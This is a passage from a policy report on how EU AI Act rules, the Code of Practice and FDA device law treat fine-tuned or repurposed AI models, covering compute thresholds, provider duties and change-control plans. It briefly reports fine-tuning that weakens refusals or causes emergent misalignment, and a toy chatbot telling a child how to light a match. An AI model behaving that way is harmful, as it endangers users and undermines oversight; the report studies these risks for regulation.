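Here the relative gap between the groups widens as the cut-off rises. A vendor that tested for bias only at a cut-off of 50 would have no result for an employer that chose 70. It could avoid this in the first assessment by testing the whole range of settings it offers, or by limiting the range to what it has tested.

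A vendor that replaces the underlying model may avoid a new assessment if it planned for newer models in the first. The new model still needs testing, because the old model's accuracy and bias scores don't describe it. A plan that allows the replacement without requiring new tests would therefore be a poor one.

A company may also want to try a modified tool on real applicants before it completes the assessment. Article 60 allows this for high-risk systems under conditions that include a test plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. The rules are less clear if the company tests an update in a live product by randomly sending some applicants to the new version. Schnurr points out that this could count as either developing or deploying the modified system, and deployment might require a new assessment first.

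### A chat system turned into a recruiting tool

In another example from Schnurr's paper, a company licenses a general chat system that isn't high-risk. Its software sends the system a prepared prompt with a job description and a batch of CVs, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't changed the system technically, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

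This rule fits the evidence on repurposing better than a rule based on technical changes would. FoloToy's Kumma bear failed even though, as far as is known, the company hadn't retrained the model it used.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody decides on a new purpose. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a chat system as a general assistant. People in HR still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and experience. Or suppose university teachers use such an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear in both cases whether the assistant is close enough to the high-risk decision to turn the employer or the university into a provider.

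Article 6(3) may exempt the assistant from high-risk classification, since it covers some systems that only prepare for a decision. A provider can decide that its own system is exempt, but the authorities can overrule it, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Summaries can also influence a decision considerably, since a recruiter may never notice if the assistant leaves out a candidate's most relevant job.

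Schnurr traces much of the difficulty to a missing baseline. Deciding whether a modification is substantial requires comparing the changed system with the one that was assessed, but a general-purpose system usually has no conformity assessment and no defined purpose to compare against. This matters little for the recruiting tool, because the adapting company has to assess the whole tool anyway. It matters more when use drifts gradually, as with the HR assistant, or when an agent given a broad task starts screening applicants without being assigned that purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend one of their principles to linked and agentic systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Classifying such a system as high-risk still leaves open which company is responsible for it.

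Members of CERRE, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. According to the paper, they bear no responsibility for its contents. Companies like these would benefit from some of its recommendations, such as keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification. The paper's point about the missing baseline is easier to accept on its merits because it follows from the Act's definitions.

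### When terms of service aren't enough

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 could partly fill this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't change this if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If a chat company prohibited hiring decisions in its terms but showed a recruiter using the system to rank CVs in its advertising, the system would probably still be high-risk.

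A chat system classified as high-risk in this way would need its own conformity assessment, which would provide a baseline for judging later changes. But the classification would also take the system outside Article 25(1)(c), which covers only systems not classified as high-risk. A company that turned the chat system into a recruiting tool would therefore become its provider only if it rebranded or substantially modified the system.

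Most developers will presumably try to avoid the classification by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. The baseline would then still be missing, and the company building the recruiting tool would be violating the developer's terms.

The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still show how the Commission reads the Act.

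### What the original provider has to share

When another company becomes the provider, Article 25(2) requires the original one to cooperate with it. The 2024 text left the extent of this help vague, which was one of Schnurr's criticisms in June. A month later, the European Parliament and Council added a list of what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough for assessing compliance;
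- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Companies that adapt a model most often lack information about its known failure modes. A developer that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations would have to tell the new provider, which could then test long conversations first. But according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't seem to require the company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, and a developer with thousands of customers may be unable to see what they do with its system.

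The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have an incentive to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so avoids both the high-risk classification and the duty to hand over documentation. A company that ignores the exclusion still becomes the provider and must meet all of a provider's duties without being entitled to the original provider's help. It is not yet clear how explicit an exclusion must be or whether the developer has to back it up with technical measures. Google's ban on using Gemini in clinical practice might be explicit enough for medical products, while a rule that permits medical advice with professional involvement might not be.

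Article 25(4) may close part of this loophole. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended version includes AI models among the things supplied and allows no opt-out. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. So a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses might still have to help a company that builds its model into a hiring tool. Schnurr found the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear, and the amendment did not clarify it. It is also hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

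Since the amendment, a breach of either paragraph can lead to administrative fines. Neither explicitly requires a supplier to announce changes in advance, so a European charity in NEDA's position would still need to require advance notice in its contract.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. For robots and other machinery, the detailed requirements will move into the EU's Machinery Regulation.

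One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption refers only to design changes, so it's unclear whether a retailer would lose it by using an unchanged screening tool for more kinds of jobs. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities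 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also affects who enforces the rules. If the same company or group developed both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office alone enforces them, with exceptions that include medical devices and other regulated products. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruiting tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a start-up built on that model.

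Companies still lack the official guidance that would settle many of Schnurr's unclear cases. In May, the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of all three ways to become a provider. It was also developing guidelines on substantial modification. Apparently, neither had been published by early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the classification guidelines to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

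### Repurposed products that are not high-risk

Many repurposed products fall outside these rules, and a talking toy such as Kumma may well be one of them. The AI Act refers to EU toy law, but the rules cover a toy only if it has to undergo an outside assessment, and many toys don't. The chatbot would also have to be a toy itself or a safety component. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety functions such as convenience or user assistance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A company could argue that its bear's chatbot is only entertainment, while a regulator could reply that telling a five-year-old how to light a match is dangerous.

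If the toy isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require a conformity assessment, so the maker has none to repeat when it changes the model. Product safety and data protection laws still apply, as do a few of the AI Act's own rules.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with AI (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that computers can detect, though systems already on the market by August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

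The Act's bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, apply to every system. The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, comes close to requiring providers to re-check safeguards after adapting a system. It covers systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break it without intending such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, safe prompt design and output filters among the possible safeguards. A company that weakens an image model's refusals while fine-tuning it for a fashion app could therefore end up selling a prohibited system, even if the original model complied.

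## EU rules on modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply whatever product the model ends up in. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A company that fine-tunes such a model therefore has to work out whether it has become the provider of a new model, even if its product isn't high-risk.

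Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

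### The one-third rule

The Act leaves open who is responsible after someone modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute, the total number of operations spent on training, as a simple indicator. A company normally becomes the provider if its modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

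Original developers often keep that figure secret. If the adapting company can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, a fixed figure applies instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵);
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10²³).

These fallback figures are usually stricter than the main rule, because most models took more compute than the minimum for their class.

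Recital 109 of the Act limits the new provider's duties to the modification. The company adds its changes and new training data to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it used itself. The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for systemic-risk models, although its FAQ presents the limit as general. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission and evaluating the systemic risks.

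The one-third rule therefore leads to new safety evaluations only if the original model had systemic risk. A company that modifies a smaller model enough to pass the one-third threshold has to document its changes, but the rules for general-purpose models don't require it to run any safety tests.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the line

A standard approximation gives the compute for training a language model:

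compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a medical company then fine-tunes it on 20,000 patient conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total.

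| Training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Fallback line | about 700 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 times less |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times less |
| Fine-tuning, five passes | 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 times less |

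Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the rule depends on whether the company trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The medical company would need 10 billion conversations to reach that threshold in one pass through the data.

On these figures, hardly any company that repurposes a model for health, finance or marketing will ever meet the test, although Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* describes it as particularly relevant to them. The Commission also expects few companies to meet it. It refers to "exceptional circumstances" in its FAQ, and in the guidelines it calls the test primarily forward-looking, because companies may use more compute for modifications in future.

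Heavy reinforcement learning is the most likely way to cross the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. By that estimate, if another company had done the later training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the initial run (40 divided by 60), which is twice the one-third threshold.

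### Changes by the original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's changes to its own model. The Commission regards everything the developer does after the main training run starts, including after release, as part of the same model's life. GPT-5-Codex, the programming version of GPT-5, would therefore be the same model as GPT-5 in EU law, however much further training OpenAI gave it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives the same interpretation of the guidelines. The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft had also applied the rule to a developer's own models, to separate new models from new versions.

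A developer may still have to evaluate the model again. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use. Under the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model, and resemble OpenAI's own triggers for updating a risk report.

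It is less clear who has modified the model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's service. The Commission wants to decide this case by case and considers control over the weights an important factor. A company that uploads training examples to OpenAI never holds the weights, so it might not count as the modifier.

### Arguments over the compute line

The main objection to the one-third rule is that compute measures how much training a company did, not what the model learned. In the experiments on fine-tuning, a few thousand examples were enough to weaken refusals or cause emergent misalignment. Hacker and Holweg conclude that no formal measure, such as dataset size or the number of parameters changed, can reliably identify harmless modifications. A compute threshold also doesn't cover changes that involve no training, such as adding a new system prompt or a document collection.

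Hacker and Holweg also describe a gap in responsibility. An organisation could fine-tune a leading model on posts from a forum full of hate speech and release the result as a chatbot. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, so unless the organisation counts as a provider, nobody has to evaluate the new model. They argue from this example that the law must cover at least some of those who modify models. The gap remains under the one-third rule, however, because such fine-tuning would use very little compute.

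The final rules may have opened another gap. Under the consultation draft, a company would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its training took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this because it would stop companies from splitting training to stay below the threshold. The final rules on modifiers omit this provision. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Apparently, neither company would then have to assess systemic risks unless the Commission used its power to designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

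Defenders of the rule can reply that it assigns duties and isn't meant to certify that lightly modified models are safe. The Commission makes some modifiers responsible because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications as large as theirs will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should allow for smaller ones. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. One developer can then assess the risks of fine-tuning for thousands of customers, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

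The rule also spares small firms. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs fall most heavily on small companies, which might leave the market, or ignore the law if they think enforcement is unlikely. A regulator that had to supervise thousands of companies would also have less time for each. A compute threshold lets a start-up work out its legal position with one multiplication.

These arguments are good where the danger is a biological weapon or a cyberattack, because the original developer has the expertise and the duty to test for it. They are much weaker for a medical chatbot. The original developer doesn't have to test whether the model misses medical emergencies, and fine-tuning may worsen a model's advice without making the model more general, capable or systemically risky. The adapting company would be seriously mistaken to treat its exemption as evidence that the old safety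 results still hold.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could compare how the two models behave instead of counting operations. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined ways of doing this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and proposed two direct measures.

One approach compares capability profiles. Testers rate each model's level in four broad areas of ability, then add up the absolute differences between the original and the adapted model. If fine-tuning raises one ability by half a level and lowers another by half a level, the total difference is 1. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company can't hide a large change by making it in small steps.

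The other compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models get 80% of a set of five-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, the similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.71. A score of 1 would mean their answers are identical, and 0 would mean they agree no more than expected by chance. In this example, fine-tuning has changed the answer to one question in ten. Comparing their accuracy would not reveal this, because both models score 80%. The full version of the score also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

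Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for legal purposes because the ability to do many different tasks is what makes a model general-purpose. A company repurposing a model would probably find it more useful to compare individual answers, since it can choose questions from its own field. But neither measure is mainly about safety. A model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, as when it starts answering requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that such changes can happen, but leave the measurement of tendencies to future work.

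Direct measurement takes effort, so they also consider proxies that a company could record during fine-tuning: cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how far the weights moved. No proxy works for every modification. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, uses no new data and hardly any compute, yet it can change the model's behaviour. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute could have a large effect when removing a skill and a small effect when adding one.

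The study proposes experiments to find a proxy for how much a modification changes a model. Researchers would apply a common method such as LoRA to several models in varying amounts and measure how much their capability profiles change. If a proxy predicted the change well, a regulator could base a threshold on it. The study doesn't set a threshold, which it treats as a policy decision. The Commission chose compute as its proxy and set the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute. It based that figure on its expectation that a modification of this size will change a model significantly, not on experiments like these.

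Such experiments could show what usually happens, but they wouldn't resolve the doubt raised in the study about whether anyone can limit behavioural change in advance. That doubt applies to every threshold based on the amount of training.

### A compute line with a check for consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that keeps the one-third compute threshold but also makes a company a provider if a "consequence scan" reveals major new risks. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists what could go wrong and ranks each failure by how severe, likely and hard to detect it is. Hacker and Holweg also considered treating every fine-tuning as significant unless thorough tests showed otherwise, but found this too burdensome for small companies.

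The table shows how they apply the test to several cases, all of which would presumably fall below the compute line.

| Change | Provider of a modified model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No | No major new risk |
| Fine-tuning on news reports about named people | Yes | The model may falsely accuse someone of a crime |
| Training a chatbot on human feedback that omits psychological warning signs | Usually | It may give harmful advice to someone who is suicidal |
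| Retrieval from outdated machine manuals | No | The fault is in the system, and liability law covers it |
| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files | Probably | The documents could enable catastrophic harm |
| Prompting a model to evaluate CVs | No | The company is the provider of a high-risk system instead |

This test fits the experimental evidence better than one based on compute alone, because the content of the data matters. But it relies on the company foreseeing the problem. Few people would have expected examples of insecure code to make a model recommend violence, so a consequence scan would probably have missed the finding that Hacker and Holweg cite to support using one. The company also benefits from finding nothing.

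Becoming a provider would change little for the medical company, which would mostly have to write documentation. The larger effect might be on its liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not for discrimination or defamation. A company that modifies a product is liable only for defects connected with its modification.

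This gives companies a reason to keep a copy of the original model and run the same tests on it and the adapted model. If the original gives a dangerous answer in 2 of 1,000 trials and the adapted model does so in 40, the adaptation is the likely cause. If both do so in about 40, the original developer may be liable. If both companies contributed to the harm, the injured person may be able to claim from either.

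Hacker and Holweg also want to extend the rule on rebranding from high-risk systems to general-purpose models. On their reading, a firm called Prompt Company that offered its staff an unmodified model as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become its provider, while one that called it "UnicornGPT" would not. They reason that a firm lends its reputation to a model that carries its name. The name doesn't affect which test results still hold, though the rule may be a sensible way to allocate responsibility.

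### Regulating adapting companies or original developers

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues considered more generally whom the law should regulate. One option is to place duties directly on companies that adapt models. They would do this only if a company's changes are likely to raise a risk to an unacceptable level and regulating the company would meaningfully reduce that risk. The duties could range from registering with an authority to testing the modified model and reporting incidents.

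One of their possible criteria for choosing these companies resembles carry-over. The law would apply only if a modification broke the conditions of the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Companies that stayed within those conditions could rely on the original argument. This would work like the contracts for reusable car parts, but the original developer would have to publish its conditions in enough detail for customers to check them.

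The alternative is to make original developers responsible for limiting what customers can do. Regulators could require them to test how modifications might increase the risk, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and withdraw access after a prohibited change. Regulators could also require a safety buffer, so that the model stays acceptably safe after the modifications its developer allows.

Another suggestion is to require developers to either block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute or run extra checks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that limit would still be 150,000 times the compute needed for one pass through the patient conversations. Compute limits may slow attempts to make a model much more capable, but they don't prevent a little training from removing its refusals.

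Neither original developers nor adapting companies know enough to manage every risk alone, so Williams and colleagues combine the two options. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary. They also recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, and targeted duties for adapting companies if those companies can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. The Commission also leaves most of the work to original developers, but it judges adapting companies by the amount of compute they use, not by whether they have broken the conditions of a safety argument.

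### Safe reference models in the Code of Practice

Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice lets a company evaluate a systemic-risk model less extensively if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted one. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for less extensive evaluation on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

The company first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

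1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
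3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows older models to serve as references even if they never went through the Code's assessment. The second makes the rule hard for outsiders to use, because someone who downloads a model has its weights but usually knows little about its training data.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. Again, there are three conditions:

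1. After looking for risks in the new model, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially, and there is no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

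If the reference model scores 62% on a virology benchmark and a new model for medical research scores 61%, the new model meets the benchmark condition. If its medical training had raised the score to 75%, the company would probably have to do the full evaluation for biological risk, though it might still use the shortcut for cyberattacks.

A low score is reassuring only if the benchmark measures a dangerous ability. If the new model is no better at virology but refuses fewer dangerous requests, only the third condition can reveal the problem. That condition covers only known differences, so a company that didn't test refusals could miss the problem. The Code does require a wider safety margin when information is missing or measurements are uncertain.

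A model that qualifies saves its provider some work:

- It doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release.
- After release, the provider doesn't have to give such evaluators free access to the model.
- If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.
- The provider doesn't have to publish a summary of that report.

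The provider still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison, and report serious incidents. The exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny, which is a drawback because outsiders would be the most likely to notice if a company had judged its own model too favourably.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were greater than the company believed. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or do everything it had skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime, unless the company has reason to think that its risks are unacceptable too.

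Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's later versions of its own model count as the same model, so the comparison will probably matter most for separately trained models, such as a smaller one released after a flagship. A company that adapts another developer's model could use the comparison only after becoming the provider of a systemic-risk model, which is very unlikely under the one-third rule.

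The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists public mental health and discrimination among the areas to consider. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. Much weaker models can also miss a medical emergency, rank job applicants unfairly or tell a child where to find knives, so these harms will usually fall outside the Code. A developer could show that its new model for health apps is no better at virology or hacking than an accepted one, then release it without outside evaluation and without knowing how often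 it misses a worsening asthma attack.

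## How medical-device regulators and US law treat a new use

A missed asthma attack usually falls outside the EU's rules on general-purpose models but is a central concern of medical-device law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated devices since 1976, so it has decades of practice judging when evidence about one product still applies to a changed version.

### Clearance for an intended use

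Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA clears a product, rather than the model itself, for an intended use, meaning its general purpose, and for narrower "indications for use", which name the condition and the patients. For example, the FDA might clear a program to flag possible collapsed lungs on the chest X-rays of adults in hospital.

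Most devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. This is a legal form of carry-over, similar to the comparison with a safe reference model in the EU's Code of Practice. But the FDA reviews the comparison before the product goes on sale, and a product with a new intended use does not qualify.

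After a device is cleared, its maker must file a new submission before significantly changing it "in design, components, method of manufacture, or intended use", according to the regulation quoted in an FDA guidance. Two kinds of change qualify. The first is a change that could significantly affect safety, which might include retraining the X-ray program. The second is a significant change in intended use, such as selling the unchanged program to worried parents for use at home. The maker decides for itself whether a change is of the first kind and records its reasons, so the system depends partly on the maker's honesty and skill.

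### Agreeing changes in advance

This rule works better for a hip implant than for software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore added section 515C to the device law to let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without asking permission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. It isn't binding, but it describes what the agency expects.

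Suppose the maker of the X-ray program wants to retrain it every year and to support a second brand of X-ray machine. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the two changes and their limits. The program will still only flag images for a radiologist, for instance.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
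3. The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks. Retraining the program to catch more collapsed lungs may also produce more false alarms, and the maker has to explain how it will control them.

The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* describes the test data the agency wants. The data must not have been used to train the program, should represent the intended patients, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.

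Suppose the protocol requires the program to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that mark. On the original machines, the retrained version finds 190 out of 200, or 95%, and passes because the interval starts at about 91%. On the new brand it finds 57 out of 60, also 95%, but the interval starts at about 86%, so the maker can't release the second change until it has tested more images. Without a pass mark set in advance, the maker might have been tempted to report 95% for both.

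The guidance also limits gradual drift. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to the X-ray program must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version changed under the plan.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can't normally cover a new intended use. *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's 2024 draft for all devices, under which planned changes "must maintain the device within the device's intended use". The changes should generally stay within its indications for use too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the draft as generally excluding changes that need new clinical data or add a new patient population. Extending an adult X-ray program to children would therefore need a new submission, even if the maker changed only the label.

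RAPS reported that Paulsen, an FDA official, said some companies try to modify a device's intended use through a plan, and advised against it. The agency has, however, authorised a handful of plans that touch on indications. RAPS gave two examples, one adding a compatible device and the other a human genetic variant. In both, the maker can specify the addition exactly and test it, but it would be much harder to write a protocol for any other health question patients may ask.

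Under the plan, as under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, the maker does not need a new assessment but must still run the tests. The American version is more developed because the agency has published what a plan should contain and reviews each plan before the product is sold.

### Where general chatbots fall

These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and most chatbots that answer health questions have not been regulated as devices. Their makers argue that the product has no medical purpose, that it only supports general wellness, or that it only supports a clinician's decision.

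The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support on 6 January 2026. The commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also found it unusual that the agency made changes this large without public comment. Law firms disagree about how much changed. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the documents as addressing chatbots, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that they are not wholesale revisions.

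The decision-support exclusion comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must inform a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency will also ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of several options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A chatbot for patients can't use this exclusion because its advice goes directly to them, not to a professional. The same assistant might qualify if the medical company sold it to nurses.

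The wellness policy covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises that companies must avoid claims about specific diseases or conditions. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even a low-risk product can come under FDA oversight if its claims or functions suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use. The clinic's assistant would probably be a device, because telling patients whether chest pain can wait until Monday suggests both.

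A general chatbot can get the same question and give the same answer as a medical device without being one, because its maker doesn't offer it for a medical purpose. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore bears on whether the product counts as a device, as well as warning users. The FDA can also consider advertising and design when it determines intended use. But the rule still depends on how the company presents the product, and patients may use it quite differently.

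This is most awkward in mental health. A company can stay within the wellness policy by presenting a chatbot as a way to manage everyday stress, but if it claims that the same chatbot treats an anxiety disorder, it is selling a device. A suicidal user could come to either version and would need the same safeguards.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. By then the agency had authorised no such device. It asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and how the risks and the necessary evidence would change if the maker sold it without a prescription or offered it to children. The agency treated each repurposing as needing its own evidence. However, the committee only advises, and the January 2026 guidances set no requirements for such products.

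The cost of authorisation also affects what reaches the public. The company behind Woebot, a therapy chatbot with scripted replies, closed the app in June 2025. Its founder told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots with far less clinical testing remained available to the same people.

### The Epic sepsis model

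The best-known example of a medical prediction tool that did worse outside its developer's tests is a model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model never went through FDA clearance, and Epic treated it as decision support.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

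| Measure | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 63% (Epic had reported 76–83%) |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 33% |
| Share of all stays that set off an alert | 18% |
| Share of alerts that were for patients with sepsis | 12% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first measure. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of sepsis cases would still have triggered no alert.

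The result comes from one hospital and an early version of the model. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the alert threshold to their own needs. A different threshold could have caught more cases, but it would also have caused more false alarms and wouldn't have changed the 63%. Epic's developers and the Michigan researchers identified sepsis in different ways, a change in the standard of harm that probably explains part of the gap. Epic later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

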